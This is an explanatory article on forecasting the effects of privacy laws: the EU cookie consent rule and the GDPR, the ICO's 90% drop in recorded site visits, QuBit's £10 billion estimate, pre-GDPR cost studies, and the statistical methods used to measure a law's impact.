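# Forecasting how people respond to privacy laws: what was predicted, what happened and what the evidence can support

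## What is being forecast, and how a law's effect is measured

A data-protection law, or privacy law, limits how organisations collect and use information about people. Most such laws give individuals some say, so their effects depend partly on what millions of people choose to do once the law applies. Governments, firms and campaigners try to predict those choices, often because they want the law passed, softened or dropped. A pre-enactment forecast is a prediction of a law's effects published before the law applies. It might estimate how many people will agree to tracking, or how many visitors and how much advertising revenue websites will lose. Some years later, the estimate can sometimes be compared with what happened. A fair comparison requires some knowledge of law and statistics, because changes that follow a law may have other causes.

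### Cookies and two European laws

Much of the argument has been about cookies. A cookie is a small piece of text that a website stores in a visitor's browser and that the browser sends back with later requests. Online shops commonly use cookies to remember a basket from one page to the next, and sites also use them to count visitors. An advertising company with code on thousands of sites can use a cookie to give a browser an identifying number and recognise it on each of them. These are called third-party cookies because they come from a company other than the site the person is visiting, and they are what most people mean by tracking.

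The cookie rule is Article 5(3) of the European Union's *Directive 2002/58/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2002), or ePrivacy Directive. It covers storing any information on a user's device and reading information already there, though it doesn't mention cookies. Both require the user's consent, given after receiving "clear and comprehensive information". A site needs no consent for storage that serves only to transmit a communication, or that is strictly necessary for a service the user has explicitly requested. The exception for requested services covers a shopping basket but not an advertising identifier.

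The consent wording dates from 2009, when the European Union replaced the original paragraph. The 2002 version had required sites only to inform users and offer them the chance to refuse. The change moved the rule from opt-out, where a firm may use data until the person objects, to opt-in, where the firm needs the person's agreement first. Each member state writes its own laws to put a directive into effect, which left room for disagreement about what counts as consent. One lenient reading was implied consent, where a site shows a notice and treats continued use as agreement.

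The General Data Protection Regulation, or GDPR, is a much broader law. The EU passed it in April 2016, and it has applied directly in every member state since 25 May 2018. It governs almost any use of information relating to an identifiable person, including online identifiers, and it covers firms outside the EU that offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there. An organisation needs one of six legal bases for using such data: the person's consent, a contract with the person, a legal obligation, the protection of someone's vital interests, a public task, or the organisation's "legitimate interests", unless the person's rights outweigh them. The law gives people the right to see, correct, delete and move their data and to object to its use. For the more serious breaches, a regulator can fine a firm up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever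 is higher.

The ePrivacy Directive takes its definition of consent from general data-protection law. When the European Union replaced the old general law, a 1995 directive, with the GDPR, it provided that references to the old law would now mean the GDPR. The standard for cookie consent therefore rose on 25 May 2018, although the cookie rule itself had not changed. Under the GDPR, consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and the person must express it by a statement or a clear affirmative act. Silence, inactivity and pre-ticked boxes do not count, which on paper leaves very little room for implied consent. Withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it.

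It also means that "the GDPR makes firms ask permission" is only partly right. A shop can use a customer's address to deliver a parcel because the contract requires it, so no consent rate is involved. To place an advertising cookie, the same shop needs the customer's consent under the ePrivacy rule, whatever legal basis it plans to use for processing the data afterwards.

### What people might do

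"How will users react?" is several questions, and a forecast that answers one of them is often quoted as if it answered another.

The narrowest question concerns the consent rate, the share of people shown a request who agree to the use of their data. This rate excludes people who never saw a request, and it depends on whether visitors who ignored the banner are counted as refusing. People may also visit a site less, perhaps because banners annoy them or because a site that can no longer target its advertising attracts fewer of them. Or they may switch from a site that asks for consent to one that doesn't, which moves traffic between sites but hardly changes total browsing. Some will use their legal rights, for example by demanding a copy of their data or telling a firm to stop selling it. And some will get around the rule. If a service withdraws from a country, for example, its users there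 can connect through a virtual private network (VPN), which makes them appear to be somewhere else.

None of these numbers can be used in place of another. A person can refuse tracking every day and read just as much as before, so traffic can't be predicted from a forecast that 60% will refuse alone. Predicting revenue requires at least one more estimate, of how much revenue an untracked visitor brings in.

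### From the legal text to the click

Users respond to a consent screen that a firm designed after guessing what its regulator would tolerate, rather than to Article 5(3) itself, which almost none of them have read.

Johnson (2023), in *Economic research on privacy regulation*, a review of economists' work on the GDPR, compares compliance to a cookbook with many options rather than a single checklist. A website can notify visitors about its cookies, offer them some choice, stop using third-party cookies (at least until the visitor consents) or block European visitors altogether. Visitors see a different screen under each option, and a site that has dropped its tracking cookies may not ask them for consent at all.

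Which option a firm picks depends partly on cost. The expected fine is roughly the size of a fine multiplied by the chance of receiving one, so a large maximum matters less if the chance is small. Johnson argues that for some websites that depend on advertising, strict compliance may cost more than even the maximum fine. Regulators' budgets and strictness also vary by country. Regulators repeatedly criticised the online advertising industry's consent practices but issued it no fines until the end of 2020, more than two years after the GDPR began to apply. The law as enforced, meaning the rule that firms obey and regulators apply in practice, can differ greatly from the law as written.

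In an invented example, a forecaster predicts that 40% of visitors will refuse tracking, and exactly 40% do on sites that offer a real choice. But only half of all visits go to those sites, and the other sites keep tracking as before, so tracking stops on only 20% of visits. The forecast was right about how people respond to a real choice but double the law's actual effect, solely because it assumed that all sites would offer one. Such a forecast is much easier to judge if the forecaster recorded which of the two was being predicted, but forecasters often do not.

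### Saying and doing

Before a law applies, nobody has faced the choice it will create, so many forecasts start from surveys. Economists call the answers stated preferences. In the simplest version, researchers ask people whether they would accept tracking. In a more careful version, the discrete choice experiment, respondents choose repeatedly between options that differ in features and price, and researchers infer from those choices how much they value each feature. Johnson describes one that Sobolewski and Paliński ran with Polish university students before the GDPR applied, to estimate the monthly value in money of several of the new data rights.

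Researchers infer revealed preferences from what people do when they face the choice. These can differ from stated preferences for ordinary reasons. A survey respondent gives a question about privacy their full attention and loses nothing by saying no, whereas a consent banner interrupts someone who is trying to read something else.

Observed behaviour and surveys are both useful evidence for a forecast. If the "accept" button is large and refusing takes three more clicks, people's choices partly reflect that design. Their behaviour is therefore probably the best guide to what people will do in front of a similar screen, but a much weaker guide to what they want or what they would do in front of a different one. Surveys can at least cover options that do not exist yet. A forecaster who distrusts surveys can test the planned request on some real visitors, or borrow figures from a similar choice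 elsewhere and argue that the two are alike.

### Visits and records of visits

Privacy laws are awkward to study because they interfere with the tools used to measure their effects. Recorded traffic is the visits that a site's measurement software logs, while actual traffic is the visits that take place. If the software needs consent to run, people who refuse can disappear from recorded traffic while continuing to use the site.

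Suppose a site gets 1,000 visits a day and logs all of them. After a law applies, actual visits fall to 950 and the software may log only 90% of them. The log then shows 855 visits, a fall of 14.5%, although actual traffic fell by only 5%. The log would also show 855 if all 1,000 visits still took place and the software caught 85.5% of them, so the total is not enough to tell the two cases apart.

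The missing visitors are also not a random sample. People who agree to tracking may be the ones who like the site and use it most, so averages computed from the log can shift even if nobody's habits change. Johnson describes some ways around this, such as using data that are not personal, like company accounts, or following a panel of volunteers whose browsing researchers can see in full. However, people who volunteer for such a panel presumably care less about privacy than most.

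### Finding the effect of a law

Even with sound measurements, researchers must estimate what would have happened without the law, because nobody can observe it. Governments do not assign privacy laws at random, so researchers rely on quasi-experiments, which are studies that look for a comparison in events the researchers did not control.

The basic method is the event study, which estimates a law's effect from how outcomes change around the date it applies. The simplest version compares the level just before that date with the level just after. A somewhat better version, the interrupted time series, extends the earlier trend and treats any departure from it as the effect. Abadie (2021), in *Using Synthetic Controls*, considers this kind of analysis effective for estimating large short-term effects. Over longer periods, other shocks also affect the outcome, and it becomes hard to separate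 their effects from the law's.

Difference-in-differences deals with some of those shocks by bringing in a group that the law does not cover. Baker, Callaway and colleagues (2026), in *Difference-in-Differences Designs*, call it arguably the most popular quasi-experimental design. The arithmetic is two subtractions and then a third. Here is an invented example, in thousands of daily visits to news sites:

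| | Before the law | After the law | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country with the law | 100 | 96 | −4 |
| Country without it | 80 | 84 | +4 |

$$\text{effect} = (96 - 100) - (84 - 80) = -8$$

Visits fell by 4,000 in the country with the law and rose by 4,000 in the other country. The method is to assume that visits in the first country would also have risen by 4,000 without the law, to 104,000, and to attribute the whole gap of 8,000 to the law. A forecast that the law would reduce visits to these sites by 4,000 would match the raw figures but miss half the estimated effect.

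This estimate depends on two assumptions. One is parallel trends, meaning that without the law, the two groups would have changed by the same amount. They may start at different levels, as they do in the table. Researchers usually check whether the groups moved together in earlier months. This can support the assumption but can't prove it, since an election or a recession could affect only one country just as the law takes effect. The estimate also depends on whether "the same amount" means the same number or the same percentage. The second country grew by 5%. If the first would also have grown by 5% without the law, it would have reached 105,000, and the effect is −9,000.

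The other assumption is that the law does not affect the comparison group. Suppose sites in the second country copied the banners and lost 2,000 visits as a result. Their visits would otherwise have grown by 6,000, so the true effect is −10,000 and the estimate of −8,000 understates the loss. Suppose instead that 2,000 of the second country's extra visits came from people avoiding banners in the first. The second country's visits would otherwise have grown by 2,000, so the true effect is −6,000 and the estimate overstates the loss. This assumption is unusually hard to satisfy for the GDPR, because the law covers so many countries and affects firms outside them.

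*What's trending in difference-in-differences?* (Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues, 2023) lists a further condition for the comparison, that the law has no effect before its start date. If half the sites install their banners a month early, the "before" figure already includes part of the effect. Firms had plenty of time to comply early with the GDPR, which applied two years after it was passed, although many complied late.

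When no single country is a good comparison, researchers can build a synthetic control from several countries the law doesn't cover, chosen and weighted to follow the covered country's path before the law. Abadie defines it as a weighted average, usually with weights that are never negative and add up to one. Suppose the covered country had 100 visits before the law and two others had 120 and 70. Weights of 0.6 and 0.4 reproduce the 100. If the two others later have 125 and 70 visits, the synthetic country has 103, and a real figure of 97 gives an estimated effect of −6. The estimate's credibility comes from the synthetic country tracking the real one over a long period before the law, not from matching a single number. Researchers can test the method by pretending that the law began some years earlier and checking whether they find an effect where there should be none. The method needs unaffected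 countries to draw on, and it fails for a country so unusual that no mixture of others resembles it.

### Why an estimate is not yet a forecast

If the −8,000 in the first example is correct, it is the average effect on the sites that law covered, over the months in the data and given how firms complied. A legislature elsewhere that is considering its own law wants to know the effect on different sites, which no such law has covered yet.

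The new law may give people a different choice. If the first law produced a banner on every site and the new one would have people choose once in their browser settings, no visitor in the data faced the second choice. The new law may also copy only part of the original. The GDPR's rights, duties and fines all applied at once, and Johnson points out that this limits what researchers can learn from event studies about any one of them. A country that adopted the consent standard without the fines could not simply use the GDPR estimate, or any obvious fraction of it. Even a law with identical text may be enforced by a stricter regulator, or apply to people who have been dismissing banners for ten years.

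Using an effect measured under one law, place or time to predict the effect under another requires a separate argument that the two situations are alike in whatever drives the response. A narrow margin of error on the original estimate doesn't support that argument, because it describes only how precisely researchers measured the original effect.

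## Britain's cookie consent rule, 2011–2012: the predicted collapse in traffic

Britain had until 25 May 2011 to write the European Union's new cookie consent requirement into national law. That April, the Department for Culture, Media and Sport published the government's forecast of the effects in an impact assessment, *Implementing the revised EU Electronic Communications Framework* (2011). Ministers could legislate for an opt-in, but they preferred to leave most of the work to industry, which would offer better browser settings and clearer information. The assessment listed the costs of both options as "Unknown".

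The department expected an opt-in to affect at least 180,000 firms and severely hinder browsing for 40 million people. It also saw a risk that users would switch to websites outside the EU and that firms would move their sites to servers overseas.

The department had paid the consultancy PwC to find out more. For the resulting report, *Research into consumer understanding and management of internet cookies*, Lancefield, Ambler and colleagues (2011) surveyed 1,012 internet users and did case studies of 20 businesses. None of the companies they interviewed could estimate the cost of complying. About a third of the users were unsure how their behaviour would change, but most users preferred the opt-in, and 59% said they would take some time to read the information before deciding on a cookie. From these findings the researchers predicted a large fall in web analytics, the measurement of what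 visitors do on a site. They also expected people to accept cookies most readily from well-known companies and public bodies, because people trust them.

The hopeful forecasts also had a weak basis. The department predicted that most internet users would feel more secure and buy more online under its preferred option, because they had said so in the survey. It valued fully informed choice about cookies at £300 million to £380 million a year by asking people what they would pay their internet provider to manage cookies for them. Of those asked, 57% said they would pay nothing.

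### The notice on the regulator's website

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces the cookie rule in Britain, put a consent request at the top of its own website on 25 May 2011, the day before the rule came into force. Few other sites had reason to hurry, because the ICO gave organisations a year before it would start enforcing the rule. The government also promised that nothing would change overnight in *New rules on cookies to be phased in*, a statement published the same day as the ICO's consent request.

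In the notice, the ICO explained that it would like to use cookies to improve its website and that it had already set one essential cookie. Visitors had to click a box to accept the others. The ICO's analytics software relied on a cookie, so it did not record the visit if they did nothing.

Vicky Brock, a web analytics consultant, obtained the site's figures for 5 May to 14 June through a freedom of information request. According to Research Live's *Cookie refusal leads to 90% drop in measured visits to ICO site*, average daily visits fell by 89%, from 8,237 in the three weeks before the change to 883 in the three weeks after it. Out-Law News's *Cookie acceptances plummet when ICO requests permission, figures show* reported a 91% fall in unique users. The BBC's *Cutting cookies cuts traffic* reported that daily users peaked at nearly 12,000 in the week before the change and at 1,409 in the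 week after.

The ICO told the BBC that only around 10% of visitors were accepting the cookies and that it could not track the rest, so these figures did not mean fewer people were visiting.

That almost certainly explains most of the drop, but the 10% figure is uncertain. Unless the ICO had some other count of its visitors, it presumably got the figure by comparing recorded visits before and after, which assumes that actual visits held steady at about 8,200 a day. But the site had averaged 6,575 a day over the previous financial year, and the new rule had probably brought in extra visitors in May. If actual visits had already fallen back to 6,575, the 883 recorded visits would mean that 13% accepted, or 21% if half the visitors had left in disgust. The recorded figures alone can't rule out either possibility, although economists later found ways to put bounds on actual losses after the GDPR.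 Brock mentioned an older method, analysing the log files that a web server keeps anyway, which could have helped to settle the question at the time.

An ICO spokeswoman suggested that acceptance was low because the site's visitors were probably more privacy-aware than most. Brock pointed out that they had nothing to gain by accepting, since the site worked much the same either way, whereas Amazon's customers could see the benefit. Internet and Technology Law's *Data on the Effect of the EU Cookie Rule*, a legal blog post, added that people were so used to ignoring banners that many might never have read this one. If so, the 10% partly reflects how many people noticed the banner. The 10% also fits badly with a survey in which most people said they would stop to read, and with the prediction that public bodies would find consent easiest to get.

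### From missing records to lost customers

Many people misread the figures as a fall in visits. BizReport made this mistake in its headline, *Site visitor numbers plummet 90% after EU cookie law change*. The following year DataIQ, a trade publication, wrote that traffic had dropped "as visitors saw the request and went elsewhere", but the data didn't show anyone going elsewhere.

*Will users opt-in to analytics cookies?*, from the Future of Privacy Forum, correctly described a fall in tracked traffic on the ICO's website, but concluded from this one site that a broad interpretation of the law would clearly be impractical. A regulator's website with a notice that visitors could easily overlook is a poor guide to how people would respond on a shop's website. The ICO expected sites that depended more on cookies to explain why, and to get more consent as a result.

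The BBC printed the ICO's explanation and made a better argument, that tracked visitors are the ones who matter to advertisers. But it also predicted that commercial websites would conclude that "they would very rapidly go out of business" if they copied the ICO. The ICO's figures could not support that conclusion because they contain no information about revenue.

### QuBit's £10 billion

The best-known estimate of the cost came in spring 2012, as the year of grace was running out. QuBit, a company that sold software for managing the measurement and advertising code on websites, calculated that the rule could cost the British economy about £10 billion. Internet Retailing's *‘Cookie law’ could cost UK economy £10bn* listed the components:

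| Assumed effect | Cost, £ million |
|---|---|
| Businesses move abroad to avoid complying | 2,922 |
| Consent requests put off new visitors | 2,600 |
| Sites require registration and lose visitors | 2,370 |
| Recommendations and targeting become less effective | 1,389 |
| Behavioural advertising produces fewer sales | 648 |
| Affiliate marketing, which pays sites for referring buyers, loses sales | 80 |
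| Web analytics services lose value | 21 |
| Total | 10,030 |

About half of the total, £4.97 billion, depends on people staying away from websites. The ICO's experience is not evidence for this part, because its software could not distinguish visitors who left from those who stayed and ignored the notice. Another 29% comes from businesses migrating. Only the last four items, which total £2.14 billion, come from losing data about visitors who stay, the kind of loss the ICO had seen.

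The components can also be added together only if each covers different firms or different sales, because a firm that moves abroad to escape the rule doesn't also lose customers to a consent request. The assumed losses vary in severity too. For registration, QuBit used research in which visitor numbers fell by *up to* 23%. For web analytics, it took £21 million off a market worth £104 million, a loss of 20%, although the ICO's own analytics had just lost 90% of its records.

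QuBit's chief executive, Graham Cooke, called the potential cost "frankly scary" but explained that the estimate assumed a worst case for consent and a strict interpretation of the law by both site owners and authorities. He added that sites could reduce the cost by making consent simple, and that regulators could reduce it by letting sites soften the request. Some headlines left out these assumptions, including TechRadar's *UK Cookie law to cost £10 billion* and Decision Marketing's *Cookies law to cost UK firms £10bn*.

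QuBit also had a commercial interest in the estimate. TechRadar mentioned that the company was about to bundle a one-click consent tool with OpenTag, its free product for managing website code. Predicting large losses that a good consent tool could reduce was useful advertising for that tool. This is a reason to want independent support for the inputs, though it doesn't make the arithmetic wrong.

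There was already some reason to doubt that firms would comply strictly. Decision Marketing reported a KPMG study in which 95% of British businesses admitted, weeks before the deadline, that they had done nothing about the rule.

### The regulator changes its guidance

In its December 2011 guidance, the ICO said that websites could not rely entirely on implied consent because too few people understood cookies. It added that relying on implied consent might become easier "over the next few years". Groom (2012), writing for the law firm Osborne Clarke, compared this guidance with the later version.

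About five months later, on Friday 25 May 2012, the day before enforcement began, the ICO published a revision that expanded the half page on implied consent to nearly four pages. The ICO began the new text by stating that implied consent "has always been a reasonable proposition". In *How the cookie crumbles*, lawyers at the firm CMS noted the contrast with the earlier guidance.

The ICO did attach conditions. Out-Law News explained in *ICO publishes new guidance on 'implied consent' to cookies* that a site had to be satisfied its users understood that their actions would result in cookies being set. A site could do this by showing a clear and unavoidable notice that users clicked through before continuing. Information buried in a privacy policy was not enough. Still, most sites could now comply by showing a banner, without asking users a question. Groom observed that the many firms that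 had waited until after the deadline ended up better off.

The ICO then followed its own advice. In a statement reproduced in SCL's *ICO Changes Cookies Policy on Own Site* (2013), it announced that from the end of January its website would set cookies as soon as people arrived, tell them so and offer an easy way to remove them. It said it was making the change because more people now knew about cookies and because it wanted "reliable information" about how people used the site. Research Live, in *ICO cites need for data as cookie policy changes*, linked the decision to the 90% fall in measured visits. Osborne Clarke reported relatively few complaints about cookies in this period and expected the ICO to concentrate on sites that had taken no steps.

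QuBit estimated what would happen if regulators and site owners read the law strictly. Neither did, so the forecast was never tested. Most readers of the headlines would have taken the estimate as a guide to the law as enforced, and the absence of a £10 billion loss in 2012 shows that it was a bad one. That absence can't show that the estimate was too high for the strict rule QuBit had in mind. The estimate may even have encouraged the leniency that kept it from being tested, since Cooke had urged the authorities to be lenient, though the ICO did not mention it among its reasons for changing its own site.

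In 2014 ITIF, an American think tank that wanted the EU to abolish the rule, published *EU’s Internet cookie notification policy has an annual cost of €1.9 billion*. Its estimate was for the whole EU and covered the cost of compliance and the time people spent on notices, so it can't be compared directly with QuBit's figure for lost sales. But ITIF would presumably have given lost sales a prominent place if good evidence of them had emerged by then, because it was campaigning against the rule.

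### Four ways to count 10,000 visits

QuBit later published data from more than 500,000 user interactions with its consent tool. TechRadar's *Cookie legislation sees few losses* gave the acceptance rates for three designs. When a site asked users whether to enable cookies, 57.2% consented. When it announced that cookies were running and offered a way to disable them, 99.7% accepted. When it only announced the cookies, 99.9% accepted.

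However, the same article opens with the statement that nearly three in five users *refuse* cookies when asked to opt in, which contradicts the 57.2% consent figure. Since 57.2% is nearly three in five, somebody probably swapped consent and refusal, but it isn't clear which statement is wrong. Explicit consent was therefore either 57.2% or 42.8%, and a careful forecaster would consider both figures.

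The example below applies the ICO's rate and QuBit's three rates to a site with 10,000 actual visits. It assumes that nobody leaves because of the notice, that people who accept visit as often as everyone else, and that the software records every visit with consent and no others.

| Request | Consent rate | Actual visits | Recorded visits | Apparent loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICO's opt-in notice, 2011 | about 10% | 10,000 | 1,000 | 90% |
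| Explicit consent, QuBit's tool | 57.2% (or 42.8%) | 10,000 | 5,720 (or 4,280) | 42.8% (or 57.2%) |
| Implied consent, QuBit's tool | 99.7% | 10,000 | 9,970 | 0.3% |
| Notice only, QuBit's tool | 99.9% | 10,000 | 9,990 | 0.1% |

If a site switched from the ICO's notice to implied consent, as the ICO did in 2013, its recorded traffic would grow almost tenfold even if its number of visitors stayed the same.

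The top two rows both describe explicit consent, but the rates differ by a factor of four to six. Differences in sites and visitors must account for some of the gap, and the counting method may also contribute. In the ICO's figure, everyone who ignored the notice counts as a refusal. If QuBit counted only clicks as "interactions", its calculation would have excluded people who ignored the request, making the consent rate look much higher.

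The bottom two rows hardly measure willingness to accept cookies. With notice only, users have no button to refuse, so the 99.9% figure mostly reflects the software's design. The 99.7% figure shows that very few people look for a way to switch cookies off, whether because they don't mind, don't understand or can't be bothered. Cooke took the gap between explicit and implied consent as proof that the ICO had been right to favour implied consent, which he said still gave consumers "clear and informed choice". A privacy advocate could use the same gap to argue that roughly half of users would refuse if asked properly.

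### The repeat in 2019, and enforcement since

The GDPR's stricter definition of consent made the ICO's 2012 position hard to maintain. In July 2019, the ICO said that sites relying on implied consent did not meet the new standard, according to the National Law Review. It also changed its own site to comply, keeping analytics cookies off unless the visitor moved a slider.

Using figures from another freedom of information request, Cross-Kovoor (2019) reported in *The ICO’s Cookie Consent Rate Dropped 90 Percent* that measured traffic fell 90.8%, from an average of 119,417 users a day in the three months before the change to 10,967 in the three months after.

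The 2019 figure is labelled as a daily average, which looks doubtful. Replying to a different request, the ICO (2024) reported 6.2 million visitors over twelve months, or about 17,000 a day, counted with a tool that doesn't need cookies. The 2019 figure is seven times that, so it may be a weekly average. The percentage is the same either way, provided both averages used the same unit.

Eight years after the first attempt, the same website got almost the same result with a different notice and a public that had seen thousands of cookie banners. This makes it less likely that the 2011 result came from the novelty of the question. A plausible common cause is that both designs left visitors unrecorded if they did nothing. However, both results come from one unusual website. Cross-Kovoor pointed out that consent could be higher if the request filled the page and made people accept or decline before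 they continued.

The ICO has since stopped using analytics cookies on its main site. It counts visitors with a script that turns each one's network address and browser details into a number that changes every 24 hours.

Other British sites took longer to change. Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues (2020) collected 680 consent designs from the 10,000 most popular websites in Britain and found that only 11.8% met minimal requirements based on European law. Enforcement has since become much more systematic, at least for advertising cookies on large sites. The ICO (2025) announced in December that 979 of the top 1,000 websites had passed its latest checks. It tested whether sites set advertising cookies before the visitor had chosen, whether refusing was as easy as accepting, and whether sites respected a refusal. Only 415 passed without intervention. Another 564 passed after the ICO contacted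 them, and 17 cases reached a preliminary enforcement notice. The ICO was still pursuing the remaining 21, and planned to keep testing and publish its next update in 2026.

On those thousand sites, British practice for advertising cookies is now fairly close to the strict reading that QuBit assumed in 2012. But the change came more than a decade later, in a different advertising market, so any cost to publishers today is weak evidence of what the cost would have been in 2012.

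## What was predicted before the GDPR applied, 2012–2018

The European Commission, which drafts the EU's laws, proposed the GDPR in January 2012, more than six years before it applied. In 2012 and 2013, officials and economists estimated what the law would cost businesses. In 2017, the advertising industry asked how many people would agree to tracking. In April 2018, a month before the law applied, Facebook told investors what to expect from its European users.

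### Four estimates of the cost to business

The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment* (2012), published with the proposal, predicted that replacing 27 national laws with one would save about €2.3 billion a year in administrative costs. The British government disagreed, and in November 2012 its Ministry of Justice told Parliament that the law would cost Britain a net £100 million to £360 million a year (Hansard, *Data Protection*, 2012).

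Two studies with American corporate funding followed in early 2013. *The Impact of the Data Protection Regulation in the E.U* (Christensen, Colciago and colleagues, 2013) estimated the cost to small and medium-sized firms (fewer than 250 employees). *The Economic Importance of Getting Data Protection Right* (Bauer, Erixon and colleagues, 2013), written for ECIPE, a Brussels think tank, estimated the effect on trade and GDP.

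| Sponsor | Method | Key assumption | Headline figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Hours of paperwork × hourly cost × number of firms | Hundreds of thousands of firms pay to follow several national laws | EU saves €2.3 billion a year |
| UK Ministry of Justice | Cost of each new duty, minus benefits | A single EU law saves firms less than the Commission expects | UK loses £100–360 million a year |
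| Google | Cost of each duty, fed into a model of the economy | Firms can judge in advance what they would lose in marketing | €3,000–7,200 a year per small or medium-sized firm |
| US Chamber of Commerce | Model of world trade | Firms lose the main legal tools for sending data abroad | EU GDP falls by 0.8–1.3%, or by 1.5–3.9% with a "right to be forgotten" |

These predictions hardly cover ordinary users. Christensen and colleagues guessed that a firm would get between 50 and 5,000 requests to move or delete personal data, depending on its size. That looks high for small firms. Of the 383 small and medium-sized firms surveyed for the European Commission's full *Impact Assessment* (2012), 54% had never received a request to see personal data under the old law. However, people could be charged for making those requests, and Britain's Ministry of Justice thought the Commission had underestimated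 the effect of abolishing the country's £10 fee, according to Information Age's *New EU data rules will cost UK £220m a year, says MoJ*.

### Taking the €2.3 billion apart

The Commission used the Standard Cost Model, which multiplies the cost of a piece of paperwork by the number of firms that must do it and by how often they do it. Officials had no official figures for the number of firms handling personal data, so they counted 42% of the EU's 21 million businesses, or 8.8 million. The 42% was halfway between two figures from the same panel of 383 firms, the roughly 36% that had a privacy policy on their website and the roughly 48% that told people at least sometimes how they used their data. This in effect left out firms that seemed to be ignoring the existing law.

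They then needed the number of firms that had to follow several national laws. In a survey, 21% of retailers sold to consumers in other EU countries. The officials applied this percentage to every kind of business and assumed that half of these sellers also had an office or representative in the countries they sold to. For each extra country, a firm would spend €5,000 every five years on lawyers, translation and clerical work, or €1,000 a year. That gave 88,217 firms with one extra country, 264,649 with two or three, and 573,407 with at least four. Counting these as one, two and four countries reproduces the Commission's figure for the cost of differing national laws exactly:

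$$(88{,}217 \times 1 + 264{,}649 \times 2 + 573{,}407 \times 4) \times €1{,}000 = €2{,}911{,}143{,}000$$

Almost 80% of this comes from the 573,407 firms supposedly established in at least four other EU countries, a number that is hard to believe. The 21% came from a survey that covered only firms with more than ten employees, but the officials also applied that percentage to smaller firms, which make up most businesses.

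Abolishing the duty to notify regulators about data processing would save another €130 million. But the Commission expected firms to spend about €180 million a year on informing people better, €600 million on showing that they complied and €20 million on reporting data breaches. That leaves a net saving of about €2.3 billion before rounding, an estimate that depends heavily on the guess that half of cross-border sellers had an establishment abroad. If the real share was below about 11%, the same arithmetic gives a net cost.

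The assessment is also inconsistent, because its annex of calculations gives a net saving of only €1.56 billion. The difference probably comes from how one cost was counted. Making information clearer would take each firm two hours of clerical work, or €882 million for 8.8 million firms. Counting all of that cost in a single year gives a net saving of almost exactly €1.56 billion, and spreading it over five years gives €2.26 billion.

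The British ministry mostly objected to what the Commission had left out. The Commission estimated that appointing data protection officers, who oversee a firm's compliance, would cost the EU €320 million a year, but it did not subtract this from the predicted saving because the cost wasn't paperwork. The ministry included such costs. According to the law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth, it counted £160 million a year for data protection officers, £90 million for reporting breaches, £80 million for assessing the risks of new projects and £30 million for demonstrating compliance. For 2016–17, when it expected the law to start, the ministry predicted £370 million in costs and £150 million in benefits. The ministry was not neutral, since it planned to use the assessment to push for a lighter law, but its estimate covered more of firms' costs than the Commission's did.

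### The two studies for American business

Christensen and colleagues started from the Commission's cost estimates and replaced the ones they thought too low. The Commission had allowed four hours a year for a small firm's data protection officer, which looks too few for the job the draft law described. Christensen and colleagues went through the officer's tasks, including a week for training staff and at least two weeks for investigating a breach, and settled on a minimum of 100 hours.

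Christensen and colleagues' estimate of lost marketing is much weaker, because the loss depends on how many customers would object to profiling and they relied on a survey that asked only companies. In that survey, by Britain's Direct Marketing Association, a trade body, 22% of companies put their likely loss at just over £76,000 on average. Christensen and colleagues treated this as a 20% chance of losing €94,000, or an expected loss of €18,800 per firm. They applied that figure to the 11% of small and medium-sized firms that sold online, adjusting for how many firms in each industry the rules would affect.

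The association had extrapolated from its survey to estimate a £47 billion loss for the British economy. Christensen and colleagues argued that their own cost estimates were more realistic than the Commission's partly because they were closer to this figure. But they had already used the survey as an input, so it couldn't also serve as an independent check on their estimates.

They then put the extra costs into a model in which firms decide whether to enter a market and must search for workers. In the model, the sector that lost most was real estate and business services, where employment fell by 0.2–0.6% and the number of competing firms by 3–5%.

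Bauer and colleagues used GTAP 8, a model of world trade in which prices adjust until supply equals demand in every region and industry. They modelled the law as an increase in costs, so their results depend mainly on the size of the increase they chose. In the mildest of their three scenarios, American firms selling services to the EU bear the same administrative costs as European ones, and EU GDP falls by 0.4–0.7%.

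In the middle scenario, firms also lose two legal tools for sending personal data out of Europe, standard contract clauses and rules approved for use within a corporate group. American firms then have to process the data in the EU, where the researchers assumed processing would cost 25–35% more. They counted data processing as 57% of the inputs of communication services, so the prices of American communication services rise by 14–20% (0.57 × 0.25 and 0.57 × 0.35). For transport services they used 58%, which seems far too high. GDP falls by 0.8–1.3% in this scenario.

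The harshest scenario adds a right to be forgotten, under which firms must delete people's data on request. In this scenario, GDP was predicted to fall by 1.5–3.9% and a household of four to lose up to €3,512 a year. Estimating the loss to the nearest euro is strange, because the researchers acknowledged that, according to the EU's cybersecurity agency, fully implementing this right was technically impossible. They also said they had left out any gains from a single EU law or from greater consumer trust.

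People who read only the headlines would have had trouble knowing which scenario to expect. The EU kept both tools for sending data abroad, so the middle and harshest scenarios describe a law that it never passed. QuBit's £10 billion cookie forecast similarly assumed a strict reading that regulators did not adopt.

### Firms that could not price the law

In May 2013 the ICO published a study it had commissioned from London Economics (2013), a consultancy. The researchers surveyed 506 people responsible for data protection at their workplaces, and 87% could not estimate what the proposed GDPR would cost their business. Out-Law News (2013) reported that 82% did not know what their business was already spending on data protection. None could accurately describe all ten of the main provisions, and 40% got all ten wrong.

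London Economics pointed out that the draft's complexity and unclear wording might be as much to blame as ignorance. Either way, the people most likely to know their firm's costs mostly didn't know them, and the minority who named a figure may have been guessing. This is a serious problem for forecasts based on asking firms, including the £76,000 figure. The 82% also matters for checking the forecasts, because without a record of what firms spent before the law, it is very hard to work out how much the law added or saved.

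### How many people would say yes

By 2017 the law's text was final, and websites had to decide how to ask for consent. That September, PageFair, a company specialising in ad blocking, polled just over 300 people who worked for publishers, advertising technology companies and brands. Journalists' descriptions of the results are easy to confuse.

Digiday's *European consumers' attitudes toward data privacy, in 5 charts* reported that 23% of respondents believed users would consent to advertising cookies from the site they were visiting, and 3% believed users would consent to third-party cookies. These figures are shares of respondents, not predicted consent rates.

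Carson, in *Europe's new privacy regime*, gave other results from the same poll, apparently about what respondents would choose themselves. If a company asked to share their data with third parties, 80% said they would refuse. If they could set their own preferences, 55% said they would reject any tracking that a service didn't strictly need, and 5% said they would accept all tracking. Zawadziński (2017), in *The GDPR Will Drain the Ad Tech Cookie Pool*, treated the answers as an indication of how online users in general would behave. But people in the advertising industry know far more about tracking than most users, and their answers were only stated preferences.

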